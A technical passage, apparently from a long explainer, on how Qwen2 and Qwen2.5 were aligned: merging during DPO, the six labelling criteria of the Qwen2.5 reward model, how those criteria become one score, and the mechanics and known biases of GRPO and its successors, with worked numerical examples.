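| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.83 / 4.84 | 59.5 / 7.30 / 11.94 | 59.3 / 8.23 / unclear |
| OnTIES | 42.1 / 4.74 / 4.91 | 58.9 / 7.10 / 12.57 | 58.0 / 8.20 / unclear |

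(The two unclear values are 24.94 and 25.67. The paper assigns them to OnDARE and OnTIES one way round in its main results and the other way round in its appendix.)

OnDARE had the highest benchmark average and MT-Bench score on all three models. There was little lost performance to recover, though, because ordinary DPO left the benchmark average unchanged on the smallest model and raised it on the other two. The losses were in individual categories. On Qwen1.5-7B, the programming score fell from 23.0 to 22.1, and the share of answers free of unwanted language mixing fell from 75.0% to 71.7%.

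Language mixing also accounts for more than half of OnDARE's gain over ordinary DPO on the two larger models. The share of clean answers rose by 4.1 points on Qwen1.5-7B and 6.6 points on Llama-3-8B, which is only about 10 and 16 more clean answers on a test of 244 prompts. Results on the other tests were mixed, and Llama's programming score dropped from 39.3 to 38.0.

The chat scores are noisy as well. Lu and colleagues put the standard deviation from GPT-4 judging at about 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.5 on AlpacaEval. OnDARE's MT-Bench gains of 0.12 to 0.24 over ordinary DPO are mostly too large to be judging noise, but its AlpacaEval gains of 0.05 and 0.28 on the two Qwen models could be noise.

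ChildTuning is the most useful comparison for judging the merging itself, because OnDARE with α = 0 amounts to the same kind of method. OnDARE beat ChildTuning on MT-Bench by about 0.2 on both Qwen models but by only 0.05 on Llama, so the tiny pull towards the SFT model seems to have helped, at least on Qwen.

Merging less often reduced the benefit. On the smallest model, with merges every 5 to 200 steps, MT-Bench scores fell towards those of ordinary DPO as the interval grew, while benchmark scores fell less. With β set very low, at 0.001, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen1.5-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.97 before training to 6.25, whereas OnTIES kept it above 6.9. With KTO, a loss related to DPO, both versions improved both averages. With IPO, another related loss, they raised MT-Bench but lowered the benchmark average by about a point.

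None of the benchmarks measures harmful or biased answers, so they don't show whether the optimizer preserves refusals. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen2 team reports no comparison of Qwen2 with and without the optimizer.

### Later use

Alibaba used the optimizer again in the offline DPO stage of Qwen2.5. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't mention it for the online stage, which used GRPO instead of DPO. The four-stage pipeline in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* has no separate DPO stage, where the team had used the optimizer before.

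Other researchers have continued to work on the alignment tax. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges models to balance alignment against calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) changes the direction of the gradients. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) selects which pairs to train on.

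Fu and Xue apply merging to the reference model instead of the updates. After each round of DPO, they combine the policies from all rounds so far, using learned weights, and use the result as the next π_ref. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the third-round win rate was 68.4%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary repeated DPO and 63.7% for a plain average of the policies. With 50% or 70% swapped, the advantage mostly disappeared, and both methods were about level with the starting model or below it.

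## Qwen2.5: what the reward model was asked to judge

The Qwen team published six labelling criteria for Qwen2.5's reward model, after publishing none for Qwen2's. The criteria cover only part of what the policy had to learn, because the team moved most tasks that a program can check into a separate offline stage.

### The offline stage

The offline stage covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and logical reasoning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* says such tasks have standard answers but are "challenging to evaluate using reward models". It doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a reward model scores a solution without redoing the calculation, so it can easily miss a wrong sign in a long, tidy derivation.

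Larger reward models are better at recognising correct answers. In *WorldPM*, a later Qwen project, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers and tested whether they preferred correct answers on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. With more training data, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no general improvement on any of them.

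To make the offline pairs, the team reused its checks from supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answered new queries, and the team ran the code or compared the results with known answers. Each pair combined an answer that passed, marked as preferred, with one that failed. If the query was to find 15% of 340, the team could pair an answer of 51 with an answer of 54, however clearly the wrong one was explained. People and automated tools also reviewed the pairs. The team then used DPO to train the policy on about 150,000 pairs for one epoch (a single pass through the data).

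For instruction following, the team had models write short Python functions to check the answers, as it had for Qwen2. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2024) describes the method for removing faulty checks. A model writes several functions for each instruction, along with test cases. The researchers keep a function only if it is right on more than half of the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right. A model then translates each function back into an instruction, and the researchers discard the function if that instruction contradicts the original. An answer counts as good if it passes more than half of the functions and as bad if it passes none, and answers in between are left out of the preference pairs. The researchers also had a model rate how well each instruction fitted the user's query, because some combinations are unreasonable,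 such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit.

The team wanted training signals that were "both learnable and reliable", and cites Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Steering Optimization*, on this point. They argue that the better answer in a pair should really be better, and that the worse one should be something the policy might plausibly write. Lowering the probability of an answer it would never give teaches it little. Passing and failing answers from the same model meet both conditions. (Xiang and colleagues make their own pairs by having a model answer under opposite principles, much like Qwen2's constitutional pairs. The Qwen team doesn't claim to have used that method here.)

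The policy probably learned very little about values from these 150,000 pairs, because tests and answer matching don't measure harm or bias. The team used the reward model for open-ended requests instead.

The Qwen2.5 Technical Report doesn't make clear how factual answers were judged. Its overview lists "reasoning, factuality, and instruction-following" as hard for the reward model and assigns them to the offline stage. But its detailed description of that stage doesn't mention factual questions, and truthfulness is the first of the reward model's six criteria. Answer matching may have covered some questions with short factual answers. For longer answers about history or medicine, preference training probably relied on a reward model that the Qwen team considered weak on facts.

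### The six criteria

The criteria are guidelines for labelling the preference pairs that trained the reward model.

Truthfulness means that answers should be factually accurate and should faithfully reflect the context and instructions. The model should avoid information that is false or "unsupported by the given data". These requirements can conflict. If a user pastes in an article with a wrong date and asks for a summary, a summary that repeats the date is faithful to the article but inaccurate. Nvidia's labelling guide in *HelpSteer2* (2024) covers a similar case with a checkbox for answers that fail to address a mistake in the prompt.

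Helpfulness is the broadest criterion. An answer should be "genuinely useful", and its content should be "positive, engaging, educational, and relevant", so a labeller who picks the more cheerful of two equally accurate answers is applying the criterion correctly. The answer should also follow instructions precisely, one of the skills the team had assigned to the offline stage.

Conciseness means avoiding "unnecessary verbosity" and not overwhelming the user with detail. Alibaba may have included it to offset people's frequent preference for long answers, which reward models can exaggerate. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that forum users tended to vote for longer answers, and that their own reward models' choices depended on length even more than the votes did.

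Relevance means that "all parts of the response" should relate directly to the query, the conversation so far and the assistant's context. This criterion overlaps with helpfulness, where the word "relevant" also appears, and with conciseness, because irrelevant material makes an answer longer. A digression can therefore count against an answer under all three criteria, and so might a safety warning that the user didn't ask for.

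The harmlessness criterion has the strongest wording. The model "must prioritize user safety" by avoiding content that could lead to "illegal, immoral, or harmful behavior", and should promote ethical conduct "at all times". The team doesn't specify which country's laws or whose morals it means. "Could lead to" is also a low bar, and a strict labeller might decide that a chemistry lesson or a crime novel meets it. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, defines harm as damage to people, devices, property, the environment or essential institutions, whereas the Qwen team's wording could also cover immoral behaviour that damages none of these.

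Debiasing means that answers should be free from bias, "including but not limited to gender, race, nationality, and politics". Labellers could presumably add religion, age or disability. The model should also treat "all topics equally and fairly", an odd phrase because unfairness usually concerns people or groups, and adhere to "widely accepted moral and ethical standards". Those standards settle questions about slavery but not about abortion or Taiwan, where the accepted view depends on the country. Chinese content rules may matter too, though the team doesn't mention them here.

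### Conflicts between the criteria

It is easy to think of prompts for which no answer is best on all six criteria.

- A user with pancreatic cancer asks what to expect. The truthful answer is that most patients die within a few years. A more positive answer would dwell on the exceptions.
- A user asks which common medicines are dangerous to take together. A full list is helpful to a careful parent and harmful to someone who is planning an overdose.
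- A user asks which of two parties is right about last year's unemployment rate, and only one party's figure matches the official statistics. An answer that treats both claims equally is less accurate than one that doesn't.

The team gives no order of priority for such cases. The closest it comes is the phrase "must prioritize user safety", which leaves unclear whether safety also outranks truthfulness, or how small a risk would justify an unhelpful answer.

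OpenAI gave its labellers some guidance on this, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company told those who evaluated its models' answers that for most tasks, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful", and warned them to expect trade-offs. This covers the question about medicines but doesn't settle conflicts between truthfulness and harmlessness. Alibaba's labellers may have had longer instructions than the published ones, as the team calls its criteria "carefully defined".

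Without a ranking, labellers have to rely on their own judgement, and they will differ even on the less political criteria. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an answer one person finds detailed can seem verbose to another, and that people may want caution on a dangerous subject but dislike it in casual conversation.

### How six criteria become one score

Some reward models keep their criteria separate. Nvidia's, described in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), gives each answer five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum then turns them into a single reward. Developers who use it have to choose the weights, so they know them and can publish them. (None of the five concerns harm or bias.)

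The Qwen2.5 team describes only preference pairs, without saying whether labellers compared the answers on each criterion or picked the better one overall. If they picked one overall, nobody had to choose weights for the criteria, and the reward model learned them from the choices. About five months after the Qwen2.5 report, Wang, Lin and colleagues stated that they trained their reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss and a single score, so the earlier reward model probably worked the same way.

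With this loss, training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. This makes the weights easy to calculate in a toy case. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of two parts: w₁ if it is correct, and w₂ if it is harmless. Suppose also that the training data contain 1,000 pairs in which the answers differ only in correctness, apart from minor matters such as style. Labellers pick the correct answer in 800 of them. In the other 200 they miss the error or are swayed by the style. Training raises w₁ until the predicted share of wins matches the actual one:

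1 / (1 + e^−w₁) = 0.8, so w₁ = log(800/200) = 1.39

Another 1,000 pairs differ only in harmlessness, and the same formula gives w₂. The table shows how w₂ changes with the number of pairs in which labellers pick the harmless answer. The last column gives the reward model's prediction for a new kind of pair, in which one answer is harmless but wrong and the other is correct but harmful.

| Harmless answer picked, out of 1,000 | Weight of harmlessness (w₂) | Predicted chance that the harmless but wrong answer wins |
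|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 20% |
| 700 | 0.85 | 37% |
| 800 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 850 | 1.73 | 59% |
| 950 | 2.94 | 83% |

In the first row, harmlessness is on the list of criteria but has no weight, because labellers' choices don't depend on it. In the last row, it easily outweighs correctness. The relative weight of the two criteria depends entirely on how consistently labellers applied each one, since no labeller in this example compared them directly. A criterion that is hard to apply, as debiasing may well be, therefore gets a low weight even if everyone involved considers it important.

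In the toy case, 100 harmlessness pairs would do as well as 1,000, because only the share of wins matters. A real network also has to learn what harm looks like, and a small number of examples may not be enough. Suppose it can't yet recognize harm and scores answers only on completeness. The more complete answer wins in 900 pairs and loses in 100 because it is dangerous. The best weight the network can give completeness is then log(900/100), or 2.20, so it predicts that a complete but dangerous answer will beat a refusal 90% of the time.

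Wang, Lin and colleagues found something similar with length. Early in training, their reward model picked the answer forum users had preferred in 82% of pairs when that answer was the longer one, but in only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group improved slowly with further training. Refusals may well be a minority pattern of the same kind, since the better answer to most prompts is the one that does what the user wants.

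Their experiments also show how much the choice of pairs matters. They trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on three public preference datasets and measured how often each version picked the better answer.

| Training pairs | Correct mathematics | Less harmful answer (RMB test) | Safety (RewardBench test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 69.9% | 69.4% | 92.0% |
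| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 72.8% | 69.6% | 93.5% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 79.4% | 60.5% | 92.1% |

The reward model scored over nine points higher on mathematics when trained on RLHFlow's pairs than on HelpSteer2's, but about nine points lower on identifying the less harmful answer. Its scores on the other safety test barely differed, so these results are not enough to conclude that RLHFlow makes a reward model worse at judging harm in general. The datasets also differ in size and in the source of their labels, but nobody changed a weight by hand to produce the differences in scores.

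### Mixing labels from different criteria

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested what happens when a reward model learns a single score from labels based on different criteria. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which labellers had picked the more helpful answer in about half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the rest. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then used the models to score pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help.

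| Training pairs | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model kept most of its ability to recognize helpful answers, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts. The researchers didn't train an assistant with its scores. They expect that such an assistant would give the harmful answers the reward model prefers.

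They also proved a more general result. If the labels depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as which criterion a labeller had in mind, then with enough data it ranks answers by their average chance of winning against the other answers. Voting theorists call this a Borda count. It depends on how often an answer wins and not on how much is at stake, so a label in favour of slightly better phrasing counts as much as a label against instructions for making a poison.

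Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score such information low, although reading it would take most users a few seconds and could decide whether the others can afford college. Averaging the benefits across users would favour mentioning the grant. But pairwise comparisons don't record how large a benefit is, and the researchers prove that no method can reliably recover that average from them alone.

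So the Qwen2.5 team can't have made harmlessness outweigh conciseness just by considering it more important. It would have needed labellers who consistently chose the harmless answer when the two criteria conflicted, and enough pairs where they conflicted.

The weights can also differ between prompts, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lets them change from one pair to the next. Qwen2.5's reward model may likewise have given harmlessness the most weight in questions about explosives and almost none in questions about cooking.

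### The reward model's training data

The Qwen team took prompts from public datasets and from a private collection of more complex queries. It generated the answers with Qwen models from different stages of training, some trained only with supervised fine-tuning and others with DPO or reinforcement learning. The team also varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

Sampling responses from models at different stages of training and at different temperatures gives labellers more differences to judge. An early model at a high temperature makes more mistakes and rambles more, which provides plenty of examples for teaching truthfulness and conciseness. Harmful answers were probably still rare unless the prompt invited them, and the team doesn't say how many of its prompts did.

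The team then added the training data from the offline stage, so the reward model was also trained on the pairs made for tasks that reward models judge poorly. The team doesn't explain why, but it may have hoped to make the reward model less likely to score wrong answers highly, which would also keep the online stage from undoing the offline training.

The likely side effect is a shift in the weights. In one row of the toy example, labellers picked the harmless answer in 850 cases. If we add 1,000 program-checked pairs in which the correct answer always wins, the correct answer wins in 1,800 of 2,000 pairs, and the weight of correctness rises from 1.39 to log(1,800/200), or 2.20. The weight of harmlessness stays at 1.73. The predicted chance that a harmless but wrong answer beats a correct but harmful one drops from 59% to 39%, although no label about harm has changed.

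The real effect could be much smaller. If labellers had also compared answers of exactly this kind and chosen the harmless one, those pairs would keep the exchange rate from changing. A large network might also learn that correctness matters most in mathematics and barely change its scores for other prompts. The direction is fairly clear, though, since nearly all the added pairs reward correct results or precise instruction following. The size of the effect depends on how many other pairs there were. 150,000 added pairs would far outnumber those in a dataset the size of HelpSteer2, but would make up about a sixth of the total if the original dataset were the size of RLHFlow.

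### Labellers and disagreements

The most useful missing figure would be the number of pairs in which each criterion decided the label. It would at least show whether debiasing affected 100 labels or 100,000.

The team also doesn't identify its human labellers, who could have been employees, contractors or crowdworkers, in China or elsewhere. Different groups will interpret "widely accepted" standards differently. The labellers' skill and supervision also affect their judgments. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared three sets of labels and found that style had little influence on the labels from HelpSteer2's trained annotators, but considerable influence on those from online volunteers and GPT-4.

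GPT-4's result is relevant because "automated labeling" produced some of Qwen2.5's pairs. For the offline pairs, this mostly meant tests and answer matching. Those methods can't determine which of two essays is less biased, so automated labelling of the other pairs presumably used a language model, which the team doesn't name. If it was an earlier Qwen model, the reward model would have learned that model's standard for a fair answer about politics.

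Disagreements must have been common. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. The Qwen team cites this paper next to its criteria, and the paper's first author, Binghai Wang, contributed to Qwen2.5 and later led the WorldPM project. The paper may therefore indicate how the team handled bad labels, though the team doesn't mention using the paper's methods.

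Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different orders and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the labeller had rejected. In a separate set of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label in only 16% of the 500 cases where the scores contradicted it most strongly, compared with 96% of the 500 where they supported it most strongly. Reversing the most suspect labels made the resulting reward model more accurate. The researchers also tried softening labels, so that a pair counts as, say, 90% in favour of one answer instead of 100%.

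Using a vote among reward models to reverse unusual labels works well if those labels are mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) presents evidence that disagreements often come from different points of view instead, and that ordinary reward models still score one answer clearly higher when people are divided. If a minority of Qwen2.5's labellers had been stricter about political bias, such a vote could have reversed their labels as errors. Keeping the labels would have preserved some of their influence, but the reward model would still have had to give each answer a single score.

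## Qwen2.5: how reward scores change the model

Qwen2.5's reward model gave each answer a single score, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) used those scores to update the policy. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO, the usual algorithm before it, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. This network is typically about as large as the policy. Instead of training one, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the prediction.

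### The algorithm

One round of GRPO works as follows:

1. Copy the current policy π and call the copy π_old. For each prompt x, sample G answers y₁ … y_G from π_old.
2. Score the answers with the reward model, which gives r₁ … r_G.
3. Turn each score into an advantage: subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

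4. Adjust the policy's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β Dᵢₜ }

- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and t counts through them. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage Aᵢ.
- ρᵢₜ is the importance ratio: the probability that π gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability that π_old gave it.
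- clip limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.
- Dᵢₜ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model π_ref. It equals u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's.
- β sets the price of drifting from the reference model, as in DPO.

Clipping limits how far one round can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, the first term stops growing once a token is 20% more likely than under π_old if the advantage is positive, or 20% less likely if it is negative. The penalty is usually gentler. If the policy has made a token twice as likely as the reference model does, D is 0.19. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the penalty subtracts only 0.008 from the objective, while advantages are typically around 1.

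Subtracting the mean suits a reward model trained on preference pairs, because only the differences between its scores for the same prompt mean anything. GRPO also uses more of those differences than Qwen2's online DPO did. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler version of GRPO, without clipping or division by the standard deviation, and shows that its update for a prompt equals the sum of one update for each pair of answers in the group, in proportion to their difference in score. Eight answers make 28 pairs, compared with the single pair per prompt in Qwen2's online stage.

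### Qwen2.5's settings

The Qwen team sampled eight answers per prompt. It used 2,048 samples in each episode and a global batch of 2,048, counting one prompt with one answer as a sample. The team doesn't state it, but each episode seems to have contained 256 prompts (2,048 / 8). If an episode means one round of sampling, the whole round also seems to have fitted into a single batch, so the policy was updated once before it generated new answers.

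In that case clipping had no effect. When the update starts, π and π_old are still the same model, so every ratio is exactly 1. Training then simply made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, minus any penalty for drifting. (DeepSeekMath's policy also received one update per round, though with 64 answers per question.)

The team doesn't publish ε, β, the learning rate for this stage, the number of episodes or the number of prompts. It also doesn't say which model served as the reference, or whether it kept the penalty. If there was only one update per round, ε hardly matters, but the learning rate, β and the number of episodes matter a great deal because they determine how far the policy moved towards responses the reward model scored highly. Without these details, an outsider couldn't work out how strongly the reward model's scores shaped the released models, even with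 a copy of the reward model.

### Two prompts with numbers

Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer's score is its quality minus a penalty w if it is harmful. A user asks how rainbows form, and the policy writes eight harmless answers. Two have quality 1, four have quality 2 and two have quality 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 for the poor answers, 0 for the average ones and +1.41 for the good ones. Because all eight answers are harmless, these advantages are the same whatever the value of w. Adding a bonus of five points for every harmless answer wouldn't change them either, since the mean would also rise by five.

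Another user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The eight answers have the same qualities as before, but the two best written ones recommend petrol and a match. The penalty now matters:

| Penalty (w) | Advantage of the two harmful answers | Advantage of the four average answers | Advantage of the two poor answers | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.50 |
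| 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −1.63 | +0.82 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 40 | −1.73 | +0.60 | +0.54 | 280.50 |

With a penalty of 1, training still makes the petrol answers more likely. A penalty of 2 makes them less likely, but raising it beyond 4 has almost no further effect on them, because the standard deviation grows too. At 40, the poor harmless answers get nearly the same advantage as the average ones, so the policy learns little from this prompt except to avoid petrol.

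A criterion therefore changes the policy only through prompts where the policy's answers differ on it. If all eight answers to a prompt are equally harmless, or equally harmful, the weight given to harmlessness has no direct effect on that prompt. What the policy learns from other prompts may still carry over, so training on a prompt about petrol might also make it more careful with bleach.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both kinds. If each answer is safe with probability p, it is

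1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. The second case is worrying because the policy nearly always answers harmfully, so GRPO seldom gets a safe answer to reinforce. In one of their tests, where the reward recorded only whether an answer was safe, half of the groups of eight contained no safe answers.

Chen and colleagues then trained several models and averaged each one's error rates over three tests for harmful answers and one for needless refusals. Ordinary GRPO lowered the error of Qwen3-8B from 19.6% to 15.5% but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 22.6% to 24.9%. Their method brought both below 2%. Among other changes, it trains the policy to imitate a safe example answer to each harmful prompt, so the policy has a safe answer to learn from even if it never produces one itself. Qwen2.5's supervised fine-tuning may have partly met this need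 beforehand, since a model that already refuses some of the time produces groups with both safe and unsafe answers.

Qwen2.5's reward model gave graded scores, so eight answers would rarely have received exactly the same score. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because if the answers are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise as large as a real difference in quality. Scores between 2.00 and 2.02 can produce the same advantages as scores between 0 and 20.

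### Which prompts came first

The Qwen team gave priority to prompts whose answers varied most in score, "to ensure more effective learning". This makes noisy groups less of a problem, at least early in training. The team doesn't say when it measured the variance, or whether it later trained on the low-variance prompts.

In this ordering, prompts on which the policy is inconsistent come earlier. If a share q of the answers is harmful and nothing else varies, the variance of the scores is w²q(1 − q), which is highest when half of the answers are harmful. With w = 4, the variance is 4 if half of the answers are harmful, but only 0.16 if one in 100 is. The rainbow prompt, with a variance of 0.5, would come between these two. Prompts that rarely produce a serious failure therefore tend to come after prompts whose answers show ordinary differences in quality.

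Prompts on which the criteria conflict can also come late in the training order. In the wasp example, the harmful answers are also the best written, so a moderate penalty for harm offsets their higher quality and brings the scores closer together. The variance drops from 0.50 without a penalty to 0.19 with a penalty of 1. These are the prompts from which a policy could learn how to trade quality against harm, but they come early only if one criterion clearly outweighs the other in the reward model.

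### Training on the reward model's own prompts

The team trained the reward model and the policy on the same prompts. One advantage is that the reward model's scores depended less on extrapolation than they would have for new prompts.

The danger is overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, including their errors. Suppose a labeller marked the petrol answer as better by mistake. A reward model that memorized this label will give high scores to similar answers to the same prompt. If the policy trains on that prompt too, it writes eight answers each time the prompt comes up, and any of them could resemble the mislabelled one. The error might never have mattered if the policy had trained on new prompts.

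Memorization could also affect the order of the prompts. A reward model usually gives answers more widely spread scores where it has fitted the labels closely, so sorting by variance may favour the prompts it has memorized best. This is speculation about Qwen2.5, because the team publishes neither the number of passes over the preference pairs nor a comparison of the reward model's accuracy on old and new prompts.

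One defence is the penalty for drifting, which keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Another is retraining the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* explored this because an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed. It mixed new training data from the current policy with 10% of the old data. The Qwen team doesn't describe retraining the reward model during this stage.

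### Biases in the formula

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two biases in GRPO, one for each division in the formula.

Dividing by the length of the answer spreads the advantage over its tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets −0.01, but each token of a 400-token answer gets only −0.0025. Training therefore discourages bad answers less when they are long, and it favours short answers among good ones. Qwen2.5's labelling criteria included conciseness, so the formula reinforced that criterion for good answers but weakened it for bad ones.

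Dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. If one of eight otherwise equal answers is harmful, its advantage is −2.65, whereas if four are harmful, each has an advantage of −1. This may be desirable for harmlessness because it penalizes rare violations more strongly, but it partly counteracts an ordering that puts high-variance prompts first.

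The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In a test with mathematics problems on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, it made wrong answers substantially shorter. For a reward model with several criteria, it would also make the size of a penalty matter again. In the wasp example, raising w from 4 to 40 would change the harmful answers' advantage from −2 to −29, instead of from −1.63 to −1.73.

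However, the repair can fail. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model produced the right format in 76% of cases when trained with ordinary GRPO, but in 0% when trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes an error that neither version removes. The policy learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and on a hard prompt these groups overstate how often it succeeds. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, a group of eight with any success has a success rate of at least one in eight. The rare correct answer then looks less unusual than it is and gets too little credit. The same reasoning should apply to a rare harmless answer.

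### The Qwen team's own successor

The Qwen team used GRPO in Qwen3's reasoning stage, then published a replacement for it in July 2025. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that training large models with GRPO could end in a collapse that they often couldn't reverse, even when they went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the settings.

They blame the importance ratio. Such ratios are meant to correct for the difference between the policy that wrote the answers and the one in training, but the correction only works on average over many samples. GRPO has just one sample at each token position, so the ratio mainly adds noise, and the noise builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

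sᵢ = (π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x))^(1/|yᵢ|)

If every token of a 100-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.7 times more likely. The exponent reduces this ratio to 1.01, so that answers of different lengths are comparable. Clipping then keeps or drops entire answers. Zheng and colleagues clip ratios more than 0.0003 below 1 or 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO baseline.

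The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, grouped into "experts", for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update, which made the token ratios change sharply. With GRPO, the team had to record which experts were active during sampling and reuse them in training. GSPO didn't need this and scored better on mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation. The team used GSPO for the Qwen3 models it released that summer.

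It is less clear why GSPO works, because it changed both GRPO's importance ratio and its clipping. Yao and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, argue that clipping matters much more than the ratio in GRPO.

Using GSPO instead of GRPO would probably have made little difference for Qwen2.5. Zheng and colleagues split each round into four updates, so the policy moved away from π_old within a round. With one update per round, all ratios are 1 and the two methods give the same result. GSPO also keeps both of GRPO's divisions, so the model still learns nothing about harm from a group of equally harmless answers.

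### Mixing several rewards into one

In 2026, several groups examined what GRPO loses when developers add up separate rewards before computing the advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues start with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, the advantages are the same whether the other answer earns one reward or both.

Worse, some conflicts disappear entirely from the combined score. For example, two of three answers to a dangerous request might be helpful but harmful, and the third a harmless refusal. If helpfulness and harmlessness each earn one point, every answer scores 1 and all three advantages are zero.

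Liu, Dong and colleagues propose computing a separate advantage for each reward and adding those up instead. On the tool-calling task, this raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. They argue that it also provides a training signal for groups like the three answers above. Each reward produces non-zero advantages there, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they still add up to zero unless someone chooses to give one reward more weight.

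Choosing a weight for each reward may not be enough either. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was trained to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned that first, at the expense of correctness. Cutting the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate advantages, accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only in harmless answers.

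*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), written mostly by interns and staff at an Alibaba team for Qwen applications, deals with the cancellation directly. Its method leaves out answers whose advantages point in opposite directions, such as a helpful but harmful one, and gives less weight to prompts with many such answers. The paper reports better results than GRPO or GDPO, including on helpfulness and safety. But the method avoids conflicts instead of settling them. In the example of the dangerous request, its strict version would discard all three answers.

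How much these refinements matter for safety is uncertain. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on helpfulness and harmlessness with several methods. On one set of test prompts, adding up the rewards gave scores of 3.03 for usefulness and 3.49 for harmlessness. Computing a separate advantage for each reward gave 2.95 and 3.44, so it didn't help. One likely reason is that the reward models gave graded scores, which rarely tie exactly as the rewards in the yes-or-no examples did.

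Their own method reached 3.17 and 3.65, a modest gain that shrank to almost nothing on another test set. It trains one policy for each reward and another that represents failures of any kind, all within a single network. When the model answers, it combines the policies' predictions for each token using weights that a developer can change without retraining. These weights are explicit and easy to publish, unlike those hidden in a reward model.

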